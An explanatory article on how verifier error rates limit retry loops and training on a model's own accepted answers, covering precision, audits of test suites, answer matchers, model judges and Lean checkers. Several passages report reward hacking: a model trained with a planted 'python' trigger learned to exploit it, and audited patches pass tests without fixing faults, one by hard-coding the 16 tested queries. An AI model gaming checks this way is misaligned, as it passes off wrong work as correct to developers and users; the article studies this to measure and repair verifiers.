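# How verifier quality limits self-improvement in AI training and inference

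## What a verifier does in retry loops and in training

A large language model can give different answers to the same question because it draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. Developers use this variation at inference, when the model is in use, by letting it try again until a check accepts an answer. During training, they feed the model its own accepted answers so that it produces more answers of that kind.

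The generator is the model that produces candidate answers, and the verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores them. Verifiers include a test suite for a program, a script that compares a final number with an answer key, a reward model (a neural network trained to score answers), a second language model acting as judge, and a proof checker such as Lean. An oracle is a verifier that researchers assume is always right and use in experiments as the standard of truth.

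Real verifiers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes and found answer checkers that reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", test suites that pass faulty programs, and judges that approve a lone colon as a solution. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

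### One coding task in three loops

Problem 58 in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, asks for a function that takes two lists and returns their shared elements, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a program that ChatGPT wrote for this problem. The program finds and sorts the shared elements, but its last line converts the result into a set, and Python sets do not preserve order. The program passes every HumanEval test for the problem but fails on an extra input in which both lists hold 6, 8 and 1.

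The simplest use of a verifier is the retry loop:

1. Give the generator the problem.
2. Sample one program.
3. Run the tests on it.
4. If the program passes, return it and stop.
5. If it fails, go back to step 2. When the attempts run out, return nothing.

If the faulty program turns up before a correct one, the loop returns it and stops looking.

Where the verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, the usual variant is best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system built at OpenAI for school arithmetic problems. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, this verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem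 and the system returned the top one. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times the size. With the smaller model they tested, results improved up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

The filter-and-train loop uses the same tests to build a data set:

1. Sample one or more programs for every problem in a training set.
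2. Run the tests on each program.
3. Discard the programs that fail and keep the rest, each with its problem.
4. Fine-tune a model on what remains.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model.

In training, a faulty program that the verifier accepts becomes an example with the same standing as a correct one. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential version of this training loop in *STaR*. Their model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and they kept the reasoning whenever the answer matched the key, without checking the reasoning itself. In each round they sampled from the newest model but restarted fine-tuning from the original one to avoid overfitting. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

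Even with correct verdicts, the loop stops making progress once the model solves no new problems, because a problem it never solves contributes no training data. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the right answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and training on that reasoning with the hint removed.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns the verdict into a reward. The name came in with a training recipe called Tülu 3, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the method popular. One step of its most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs as follows in the account of Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*:

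1. Sample a group of programs for one problem.
2. Score each program. With tests as the verifier, a pass earns 1 and a failure 0.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each program's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

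Suppose two programs in a group of eight pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. If one of the two passing programs is the incorrect one with the set in its last line, it receives the same +1.73 as the correct one, and the update makes both more likely. A group in which all the programs pass or all fail gives no signal.

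### How far to trust an accepted answer

Two rates describe a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR. It equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

Neither rate tells a user what he or she most wants to know after the tests have passed, namely how likely it is that the program is correct. That quantity is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. Let *p* be the chance that one sampled answer to a given task is correct. A sample is correct and accepted with probability TPR × *p*, and wrong but accepted with probability FPR × (1 − *p*). Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

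precision = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which analyses how to spend computation at inference, builds its formula for the success of a retry scheme from the same quantities. The relation becomes easier to read in odds, that is, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Dividing the accepted correct answers by the accepted wrong ones gives

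odds that an accepted answer is correct = *p*/(1 − *p*) × TPR/FPR

The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds before verification. The verifier's only effect is to multiply those odds by TPR/FPR.

When a verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 accepts a sample, the odds that the sample is correct rise by a factor of 19. On a task that the generator solves 20% of the time, the odds rise from 0.25 to 4.75, which gives a precision of 82.6%. On a task that it solves 2% of the time, they rise from about 0.0204 to 0.388, and precision is 27.9%. Out of 10,000 samples, the verifier accepts 1,900 correct and 400 wrong ones on the first task. On the second, it accepts 190 correct and 490 wrong ones, because far fewer of the samples are correct to begin with.

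| Chance that a sample is correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 82.6% |
| 5% | 475 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 50.0% |
| 2% | 190 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 27.9% |

The verifier is the same in every row, with an FPR of 5%, but harder tasks give it fewer correct answers to accept. A pass therefore deserves reasonable confidence on an easy task but is more likely than not to be a mistake on a hard one. To restore 82.6% precision on the task with a 2% solve rate, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.4%.

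False negatives reduce precision less than false positives do. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the test suites of CodeContests, a competitive programming data set, on solutions that the data set lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed, often because the problem allows several outputs but the tests accept only one. If a suite rejected half of all correct programs at random, the TPR in the example would drop from 0.95 to about 0.48 and the multiplier from 19 to about 9.5. A false positive rate ten times higher would instead cut the multiplier to 1.9.

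A single summary number is not enough to describe a verifier. One with a TPR of 0.901 and an FPR of 0.001 has a J of 0.90, the same as the verifier in the table, but its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 901, which gives 94.8% precision on the task with the 2% solve rate. Precision is the relevant measure when someone will use accepted answers or train on them. J matters in reinforcement learning because, if the verifier's errors are random, the sign of J determines whether the model learns or unlearns.

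In practice, both rates vary from task to task, and the FPR also depends on which wrong answers a generator tends to produce. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran much fuller tests on programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, which limits what retrying can achieve. They suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile code. That may be true, but the odds formula predicts a good part of the pattern without it, because a weaker model starts from lower odds and would have lower precision even with an identical FPR.

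### Random, persistent and exploitable errors

Verifiers usually accept some wrong answers more readily than others, but the formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. The pattern of these errors matters as much as their rate.

A random error is a wrong verdict that occurs by chance, independently on each run and regardless of what the answer looks like. Flaky tests, which can both pass and fail the same code, come close to this. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same candidate solution. Some of these suites occasionally failed the reference solution. Running such a suite several times and taking the majority verdict removes much of the error. Researchers usually simulate random error in experiments by flipping the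 verdict with a fixed probability.

A persistent error is a wrong verdict that the same answer receives every time. HumanEval's tests for problem 58 accept the program with the set in its last line on every run, so only a new test can catch the mistake. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied such errors in MBPP, another collection of small programming tasks, which has about three tests per task. During training, a persistent error rewards a particular wrong program on a particular task every time the model produces it, so the error does not average out.

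The difference lies in the test suite rather than the bug. Two of the SWE-bench Lite problems also involve Python sets, and a program that doesn't order the elements passes their tests on some runs and fails on others.

An exploitable error is a persistent false positive that the model can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted one. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained this way began to write Python-like code, which nothing executed, followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its share of correct first answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an exact verifier.

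Egashira and colleagues call both persistent and exploitable errors "systematic", since both depend on the content of the answer. Whether such an error is exploitable depends on the model as well as the verifier, because the model must already produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A false positive rate (FPR) measured before training can therefore mislead. Random flips leave the FPR unchanged, but a model that learns a trigger raises the FPR of the verifier used to train it.

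### Coverage, and why it is not enough

A verifier can select a correct answer only if the generator has produced one. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, even if the correct one can't be identified. For a single task and independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the solve rate. The task with the 2% solve rate has a coverage of 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. Its precision under the verifier above is 27.9% for any number of attempts.

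For a whole benchmark, researchers average coverage over the problems. Brown and colleagues found that on a sample of problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried to pick the right answer without an oracle, using a majority vote, a reward model's scores, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Selection levelled off at around 100 attempts, although coverage kept rising.

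Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to school arithmetic problems and judged more than 90% of them sound, so the verifiers' shortfall does not seem to come from a lack of sound reasoning to detect. On SWE-bench Lite, where test suites check the answers, the share of faults that one model repaired rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The 56% counts every fix that passed the tests, so it includes any incorrect ones the tests missed.

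*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) finds the same split. Coverage rises with the number of samples while the accuracy of the selected answer flattens out, and where correct answers are rare, the verifier often ranks a wrong one first. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a small proof that sampling alone cannot close the gap. If a generator proposes each of several actions equally often and exactly one is wrong, the distribution of proposals is the same whichever action is wrong, so no number of samples can identify it. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as a test, a proof checker or a trained reviewer.

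Training needs coverage too. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a problem that the model has no chance of answering correctly stays unsolved permanently, because there is no correct answer for the reward to reinforce. Training can also reduce coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that after training, a model may do better on its first attempt but solve fewer problems within 256 attempts. Every loop therefore needs both a generator that sometimes succeeds and a verifier that recognises the success.

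## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

The TPR and the FPR determine how far to trust an accepted answer, but few verifiers come with either figure. To estimate them, someone has to label a sample of answers by a more trustworthy method than the verifier itself and compare the labels with the verdicts. The work has six steps:

1. Sample answers from the generator that the verifier will check, on the kind of task it will meet.
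2. Run the verifier on all of them and separate the accepted answers from the rejected ones. Keep a third pile for answers on which the verifier crashed or ran out of time.
3. Label a random sample from the accepted pile and another from the rejected pile.
4. Scale each sample up to the size of its pile, then compute the TPR and the FPR with an interval around each.
5. Compute both rates again for each type of task and each level of difficulty.
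6. Repeat the measurement when the generator changes.

The verifier from the earlier example has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. On 10,000 answers from a generator that solves 20% of its tasks, it accepts 2,300 and rejects 7,700. A reviewer who does not know the true rates labels 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers, and finds that 35 of the accepted ones are wrong and 3 of the rejected ones are correct. Scaled up to all 10,000 answers, this gives an estimated 1,898 correct and 402 wrong answers among the accepted, and 116 correct and 7,584 wrong among the rejected. The estimated TPR is 1,898 out of 2,014, or 94.2%, and the estimated FPR is 402 out of 7,986, or 5.0%.

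The FPR estimate is more precise than the TPR estimate. The 95% interval around 35 out of 200 runs from about 13% to 23%, which puts the FPR between 3.8% and 6.6%. The TPR estimate depends on only three correct answers out of 200 in the rejected pile. The interval around that proportion runs from 0.5% to 4.3%, and because each labelled answer in the pile stands for 38 others, the TPR could be anywhere from 85% to 98%.

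A reviewer who labels only the rejected answers learns what share of them were correct, whereas the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% of them, or about 87,000, were correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, at one point quote this as a false negative rate of 38%. The rejected answers came from about a million samples. If the checker also accepted, say, 700,000 correct answers, its false negative rate was 87,000 out of 787,000, or 11%.

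During training, Cai and colleagues themselves use the right denominator, the number of correct answers. To estimate it, they send a small random share of the rejected answers to a second verifier and scale up the number of verdicts it overturns. If they re-check 10% and the second verifier overturns 12 verdicts, they count 120 false negatives. They add these to the accepted answers, all of which they treat as correct. That assumption suits a rule-based checker, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it leaves the FPR unmeasured. Measuring it requires an audit of the accepted answers, because Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers can observe during training is in general not enough to detect accepted errors.

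The labels can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues had two language models re-grade each rejected answer and counted it as correct only if both judged it correct. They then checked 200 of the answers counted as correct by hand and found one mistake. This is good evidence that the answers they counted were correct, but they did not check for correct answers that either model had missed, so the true share of rejected answers that were correct may be higher than 38.5%.

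### How many labels a very low error rate takes

If a verifier rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, its FPR is not necessarily close to zero. A verifier with an FPR of 0.5% would still reject all 300 about 22% of the time, since 0.995^300 ≈ 0.22. As a rule of thumb, when *n* trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 1% for 300 trials.

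On hard tasks, a pass is much stronger evidence of a correct answer when the verifier's false positive rate is 0.1% than when it is 1%. For a task with a 2% solve rate and a verifier with a TPR of 0.95, the table shows the lowest precision consistent with each record of zero false positives.

| Wrong answers checked, none accepted | Highest plausible FPR | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
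| 100 | 3% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Labeling accepted answers gives a much more precise estimate of the FPR for the same number of labels, because all the false positives are among them. With an FPR of 0.1%, the verifier accepts about 190 correct and 10 wrong answers out of 10,000 on this task. A reviewer who labels those 200 finds all ten errors and can place the FPR between roughly 0.06% and 0.19%. A random sample of 200 from the 10,000 would contain a false positive only about one time in five. Labeling accepted answers does require running the generator and the verifier 10,000 times, which is usually practical with a test suite or an answer matcher.

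These figures hold only if each answer is an independent trial, but answers to the same problem are not independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one problem. With groups of eight, that correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 7 × 0.53, or 4.7, so 800 labelled answers carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, but the interval must be wider either way. Labels are therefore better spread over many problems, with only a few answers to each.

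### Test suites

A short test suite errs mostly by accepting wrong programs. Liu and colleagues, who reported the faulty program for problem 58, built a tool called EvalPlus that generates additional test inputs. They used it to make HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests as the original, and a similar extension of MBPP called MBPP+. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass@k dropped by as much as 28.9% on HumanEval+. They also cite Zhang's work on the leaky MBPP tests, which found that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a fuller suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were actually wrong, so the fuller suite had rejected the rest by mistake.

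More recent audits cover larger tasks, in which a model repairs faults in real software projects. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such faults screened by human annotators. Rajan gave a language model the fault report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' own fix, and asked it for patches that pass the tests without fixing the fault. A patch counted only if it behaved differently from the developers' fix when both ran on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs.

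Some of these patches may be legitimate, because two correct programs can differ on an input that isn't in the fault report. Counting only differences on inputs from the report lowers the shares to 8.2% and 21.8%. All of these percentages measure the share of tasks on which a determined attacker can find a wrong patch that passes, whereas an FPR measures the share of ordinary wrong answers that pass. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around 22.4% runs from 13% to 36%.

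To estimate a rate closer to ordinary use, Rajan audited the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had trained it on patches that passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these, leaving out patches identical to the developers' fix, and found that 19.4% behaved differently from that fix on an input from the fault report. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. When a second model's review was added, the share was 6.4% if both models had to judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if only one had to. One such patch loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers. The same method gave 5.4% and 2.3% for two other training sets, R2E-Gym and Open-SWE-Traces. No human labelled any of these patches. The figures correspond to a precision of about 90% to 98%, but they can't be used to calculate an FPR because the data don't include rejected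 patches.

Repairing the suites was harder than finding the gaps. A language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives. In a run that didn't check the tests against the developers' fix, a model used as a judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests on both the correct and the wrong patches confirmed only one. The first version of the study relied on such verdicts when it claimed repairs for 9 of 11 tasks, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat. Rajan later required every new test to pass on the correct patch and fail on the wrong one, and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data.

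OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail tasks with unfair tests. But it implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid and noted that a looser criterion would bring its figure closer to 5%.

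The two audits do not conflict. Rajan found wrong patches among those the tests accepted, while OpenAI started from tasks that models failed and found tests that reject correct solutions. A test suite can have both faults, even on the same task, if it checks an irrelevant detail and leaves the main behaviour untested.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It later withdrew the recommendation: OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the problems to tasks that are too strict, too vague or misleading. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed the whole set and repaired or removed 480 tasks. They sorted these by their main defect:

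| Defect | Tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grading scripts or environment decide the result | 247 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests require something that the instructions omit | 141 | Correct solutions fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 34 | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Instructions give away tests or solution | 22 | The task becomes easier |
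| Other | 21 | |

In one task of the second type, the instructions led two models to report an application's name as "Sample.app", but the tests expected "Sample" because the developers' fix happened to remove ".app". In a task with too few tests, a new cache could pass without storing anything.

In the table, false negatives were by far the main problem, but the review was more likely to find them than false positives. Part of the review examined only failed attempts, and the engineers did not write new tests where the existing ones were too weak. When Rajan attacked 100 of the tasks that remained after this repair, 23 accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches handled database queries by looking them up in a table of the 16 queries that the tests use.

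To check a repaired instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix. They kept the repair only if this engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This checks directly for false negatives, but it is slow. The engineers who reviewed the 200 tasks flagged in the last round spent 404 hours, about two hours per task. The revised tasks seem to have very few false negatives left, at least for strong models. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of them, so the tests wrongly reject at most 0.6% of its patches. A high pass rate does not limit the false positive rate in the same way.

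### Answer matchers and model judges

Answer matchers, which compare a final answer with a key, err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the rule-based matchers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average TPR of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* puts the TPR below 0.6 on WebInstruct-Verified, a data set whose answers are more varied and less structured. A matcher that works well on school mathematics can therefore reject more than 40% of the correct answers on other material.

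*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a way to count false negatives without labelling anything. The audit rewrites each answer in the answer key in ways that cannot change its meaning, then submits the rewrite to the matcher, so every rejection is an error. Four common matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them, from the same software library, disagreed on 49.9% of the cases.

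Whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematical notation, accounted for 93.0% of the failures in the library's default configuration. A full stop after the answer could be enough for the library to reject it. A large part of the error is therefore easy to remove. Models do not produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not the TPR that a developer would see in use.

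The same audit shows why the procedure breaks results down by type of task. One matcher accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one. Xin sorted these answers by the size of the correct answer. The matcher rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The matcher allows a relative difference of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. A developer who saw only the 16.0% might take it for noise, but a model working on problems with large answers would get credit for every off-by-one error.

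This matcher also failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers. The measured error rates depend on how a developer counts these cases. If a crash counts as a rejection, a matcher that crashes on every wrong answer appears to have an FPR of zero, so the procedure records cases without a verdict separately.

Model judges usually err in the opposite direction and accept too much. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, the judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 0.838/0.336, or about 2.5. If the generator solves a task 20% of the time, only 38% of the answers the judge accepts are correct.

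Other judges do better, although a bias towards acceptance is common. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge that graded answers against lists of criteria had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical questions, and 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science questions. In the repair experiment described above, the judge had to say whether a new test would block a given wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the test, and 30 of them were wrong.

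One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which had a false positive rate of only 2.0% in another study in the survey but rejected 39.2% of correct answers. Raising the score at which a reward model accepts an answer can reduce false positives but increase false negatives. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their comparison that the direction of error also depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. Knowing a verifier's type is therefore not a substitute for measuring its errors.

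### Proof checkers

Most errors in Lean benchmarks enter before the proof checker runs, when someone translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 faults that a machine could certify, for example with a counterexample to the statement. Dividing 4,833 by 10,000 would not give an error rate, because the same problem often appears in several variants and not every finding is a real fault.

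Many of the findings concern conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also returns 0. If a benchmark uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers, the formal statement may look right but mean something else.

Faulty statements can produce either kind of error. In an early version of one CombiBench problem, the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could pass with a trivial proof that didn't solve the intended problem. A problem in ProverBench causes the opposite error. Its source gives a formula for the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped, which makes the claim false, so a model cannot prove it however well it understands the mathematics. These are extreme cases of persistent error, because almost any attempt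 at the first problem could pass and no attempt at the second could. A developer would learn little about either problem from an average over a benchmark.

The checking software can have faults too. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success without a properly checked proof. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, relied on this bug. Translation is a larger risk where no human writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite a system with a precision of 84.5% that automatically translates each answer into Lean before trying to prove it.

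### Why a measured rate goes out of date

A verifier's error rate depends on the generator whose answers it checks, so a measured rate can become out of date when either one changes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models both as generators and as judges, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, without showing the judges the reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate (FPR) was therefore 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Qwen3-32B.

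Strong generators' mistakes may be harder to detect only because these generators fail on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. To reduce this problem, Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once. They also found that weak models more often made visible slips, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looked like a sound argument.

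Difficulty affected judges' error rates more on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. A developer who gives an improving generator harder problems can thus expect the judge to accept more wrong answers and reject more correct ones.

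Precision can rise even as the verifier gets worse. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from either generator, and that the weak generator is right 30% of the time and the strong one 70%. With a false positive rate (FPR) of 32%, verification raises the weak generator's precision from 30% to 56%. With an FPR of 83%, it raises the strong generator's precision from 70% to only 73%. The strong generator's accepted answers are more often correct, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the generator. A higher FPR for strong generators is therefore consistent with the lower precision that Stroebl and colleagues found for weak ones.

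As a model improves, a rejection also becomes more likely to be the verifier's mistake, even if both error rates stay the same. Suppose the tests for 5% of a benchmark's tasks reject every solution, and the rest are graded perfectly. A model that produces a correct solution for 40% of the tasks fails 62% of them, and about 3% of those failures are correct solutions that the tests rejected. For a model that is right on 97% of the tasks, the failure rate is 7.9%, and 62% of the failures are correct solutions. Dan and colleagues describe this pattern in SWE-Bench Pro, where faulty tasks caused a growing share of the remaining failures as agents improved.

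Error rates are less certain to drift in the same way during reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than successive versions of one model in training, and their judges had no answer key. With a test suite or an answer matcher, arguing a wrong solution well does not make it more likely to pass. In Zhang's experiment with leaky MBPP tests, the amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference, and recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

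## Retrying and selecting answers at inference

Before running a retry loop, a developer who knows the verifier's true and false positive rates can calculate how often the loop will return a correct answer. The same calculation shows how many attempts to allow and whether to use further computation for more samples, another generator or more checking.

### The ceiling on a retry loop

Each attempt at a task ends in one of three ways. With probability *a* = TPR × *p*, the generator produces a correct answer and the verifier accepts it. With probability *b* = FPR × (1 − *p*), the answer is wrong but the verifier accepts it. Otherwise, the verifier rejects the answer and the loop continues. An attempt therefore ends the loop with probability *s* = *a* + *b*.

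The loop reaches attempt *k* only if the verifier has rejected the previous *k* − 1 answers, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1). Multiplying this by *a* gives the chance of returning a correct answer on exactly that attempt. Adding up the first *K* attempts gives

chance of a correct answer within *K* attempts = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*K*)

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts an answer within *K* attempts. More attempts raise only the second factor, so even unlimited retries cannot take the success rate above *a*/*s*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that the same formula holds for a system that draws all *K* samples at once and returns a random accepted one, so running the attempts in parallel saves time without changing the accuracy.

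The verifier from the earlier examples has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. On a task that the generator solves 20% of the time, *a* is 0.19 and *s* is 0.23, so the ceiling is 82.6%. Ten attempts reach 76.6%. On a task with a 2% solve rate, *a* is 0.019, *s* is 0.068 and the ceiling is 27.9%, even though coverage approaches 100% as the attempts increase. If tasks are split evenly between these two kinds, unlimited retries succeed on 55.3% of them. A stronger model that solves 60% of the tasks on its first attempt, with no verifier, does better than that.

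Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse this loop under the name "accept-if-correct", building on earlier work by Dorner and colleagues, *ROC-n-Reroll* (2025). The loop takes 1/*s* attempts on average, which is about 4 on the easier task and 15 on the harder one. Their result for its accuracy can be rearranged to show what retrying adds to a single sample:

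ceiling = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*) × J/*s*

Retrying therefore helps whenever J is positive, but J alone does not determine the gain, because *s* also depends on the verifier. The stricter verifier from the earlier comparison has the same J of 0.90, but its ceiling on the harder task is 94.8%. It also rejects far more answers, so the loop takes 53 attempts on average instead of 15.

These calculations assume the same FPR on every task. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the public tests of CodeContests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but a large share of them on a few. This unevenness raises the average ceiling. Suppose all tasks have a 2% solve rate, and the FPR is zero on half of them and 10% on the other half. The ceiling is then 100% on the first half and 16.2% on the second, for an average of 58.1%. A uniform FPR of 5% would give a ceiling of only 27.9%. A developer who puts an average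 FPR into the formula can therefore badly underestimate what retrying will achieve.

A small number of attempts may not come near the ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that over *K* attempts, false positives lower the chance of success by at most *K* × FPR, compared with a verifier that has the same TPR and never accepts a wrong answer. With ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point at an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 5%, the bound is 50 points, too loose to be useful.

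### When another attempt does harm

The formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In many applications a wrong answer is worse. For example, someone may deploy a faulty program that passed its tests. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −*c*. The table covers 10,000 tasks, half with a solve rate of 20% and half with 2%, and sets *c* = 1.

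| Attempts allowed | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,045 | 445 | 8,510 | 600 |
| 3 | 2,511 | 1,159 | 6,330 | 1,352 |
| 9 | 4,393 | 2,478 | 3,129 | 1,915 |
| 20 | 5,164 | 3,587 | 1,249 | 1,577 |
| Unlimited | 5,527 | 4,473 | 0 | 1,054 |

Retrying is worthwhile up to the ninth attempt. After that, it still produces more correct answers, but it adds wrong ones faster. Unlimited retrying leaves the user worse off than stopping after three attempts.

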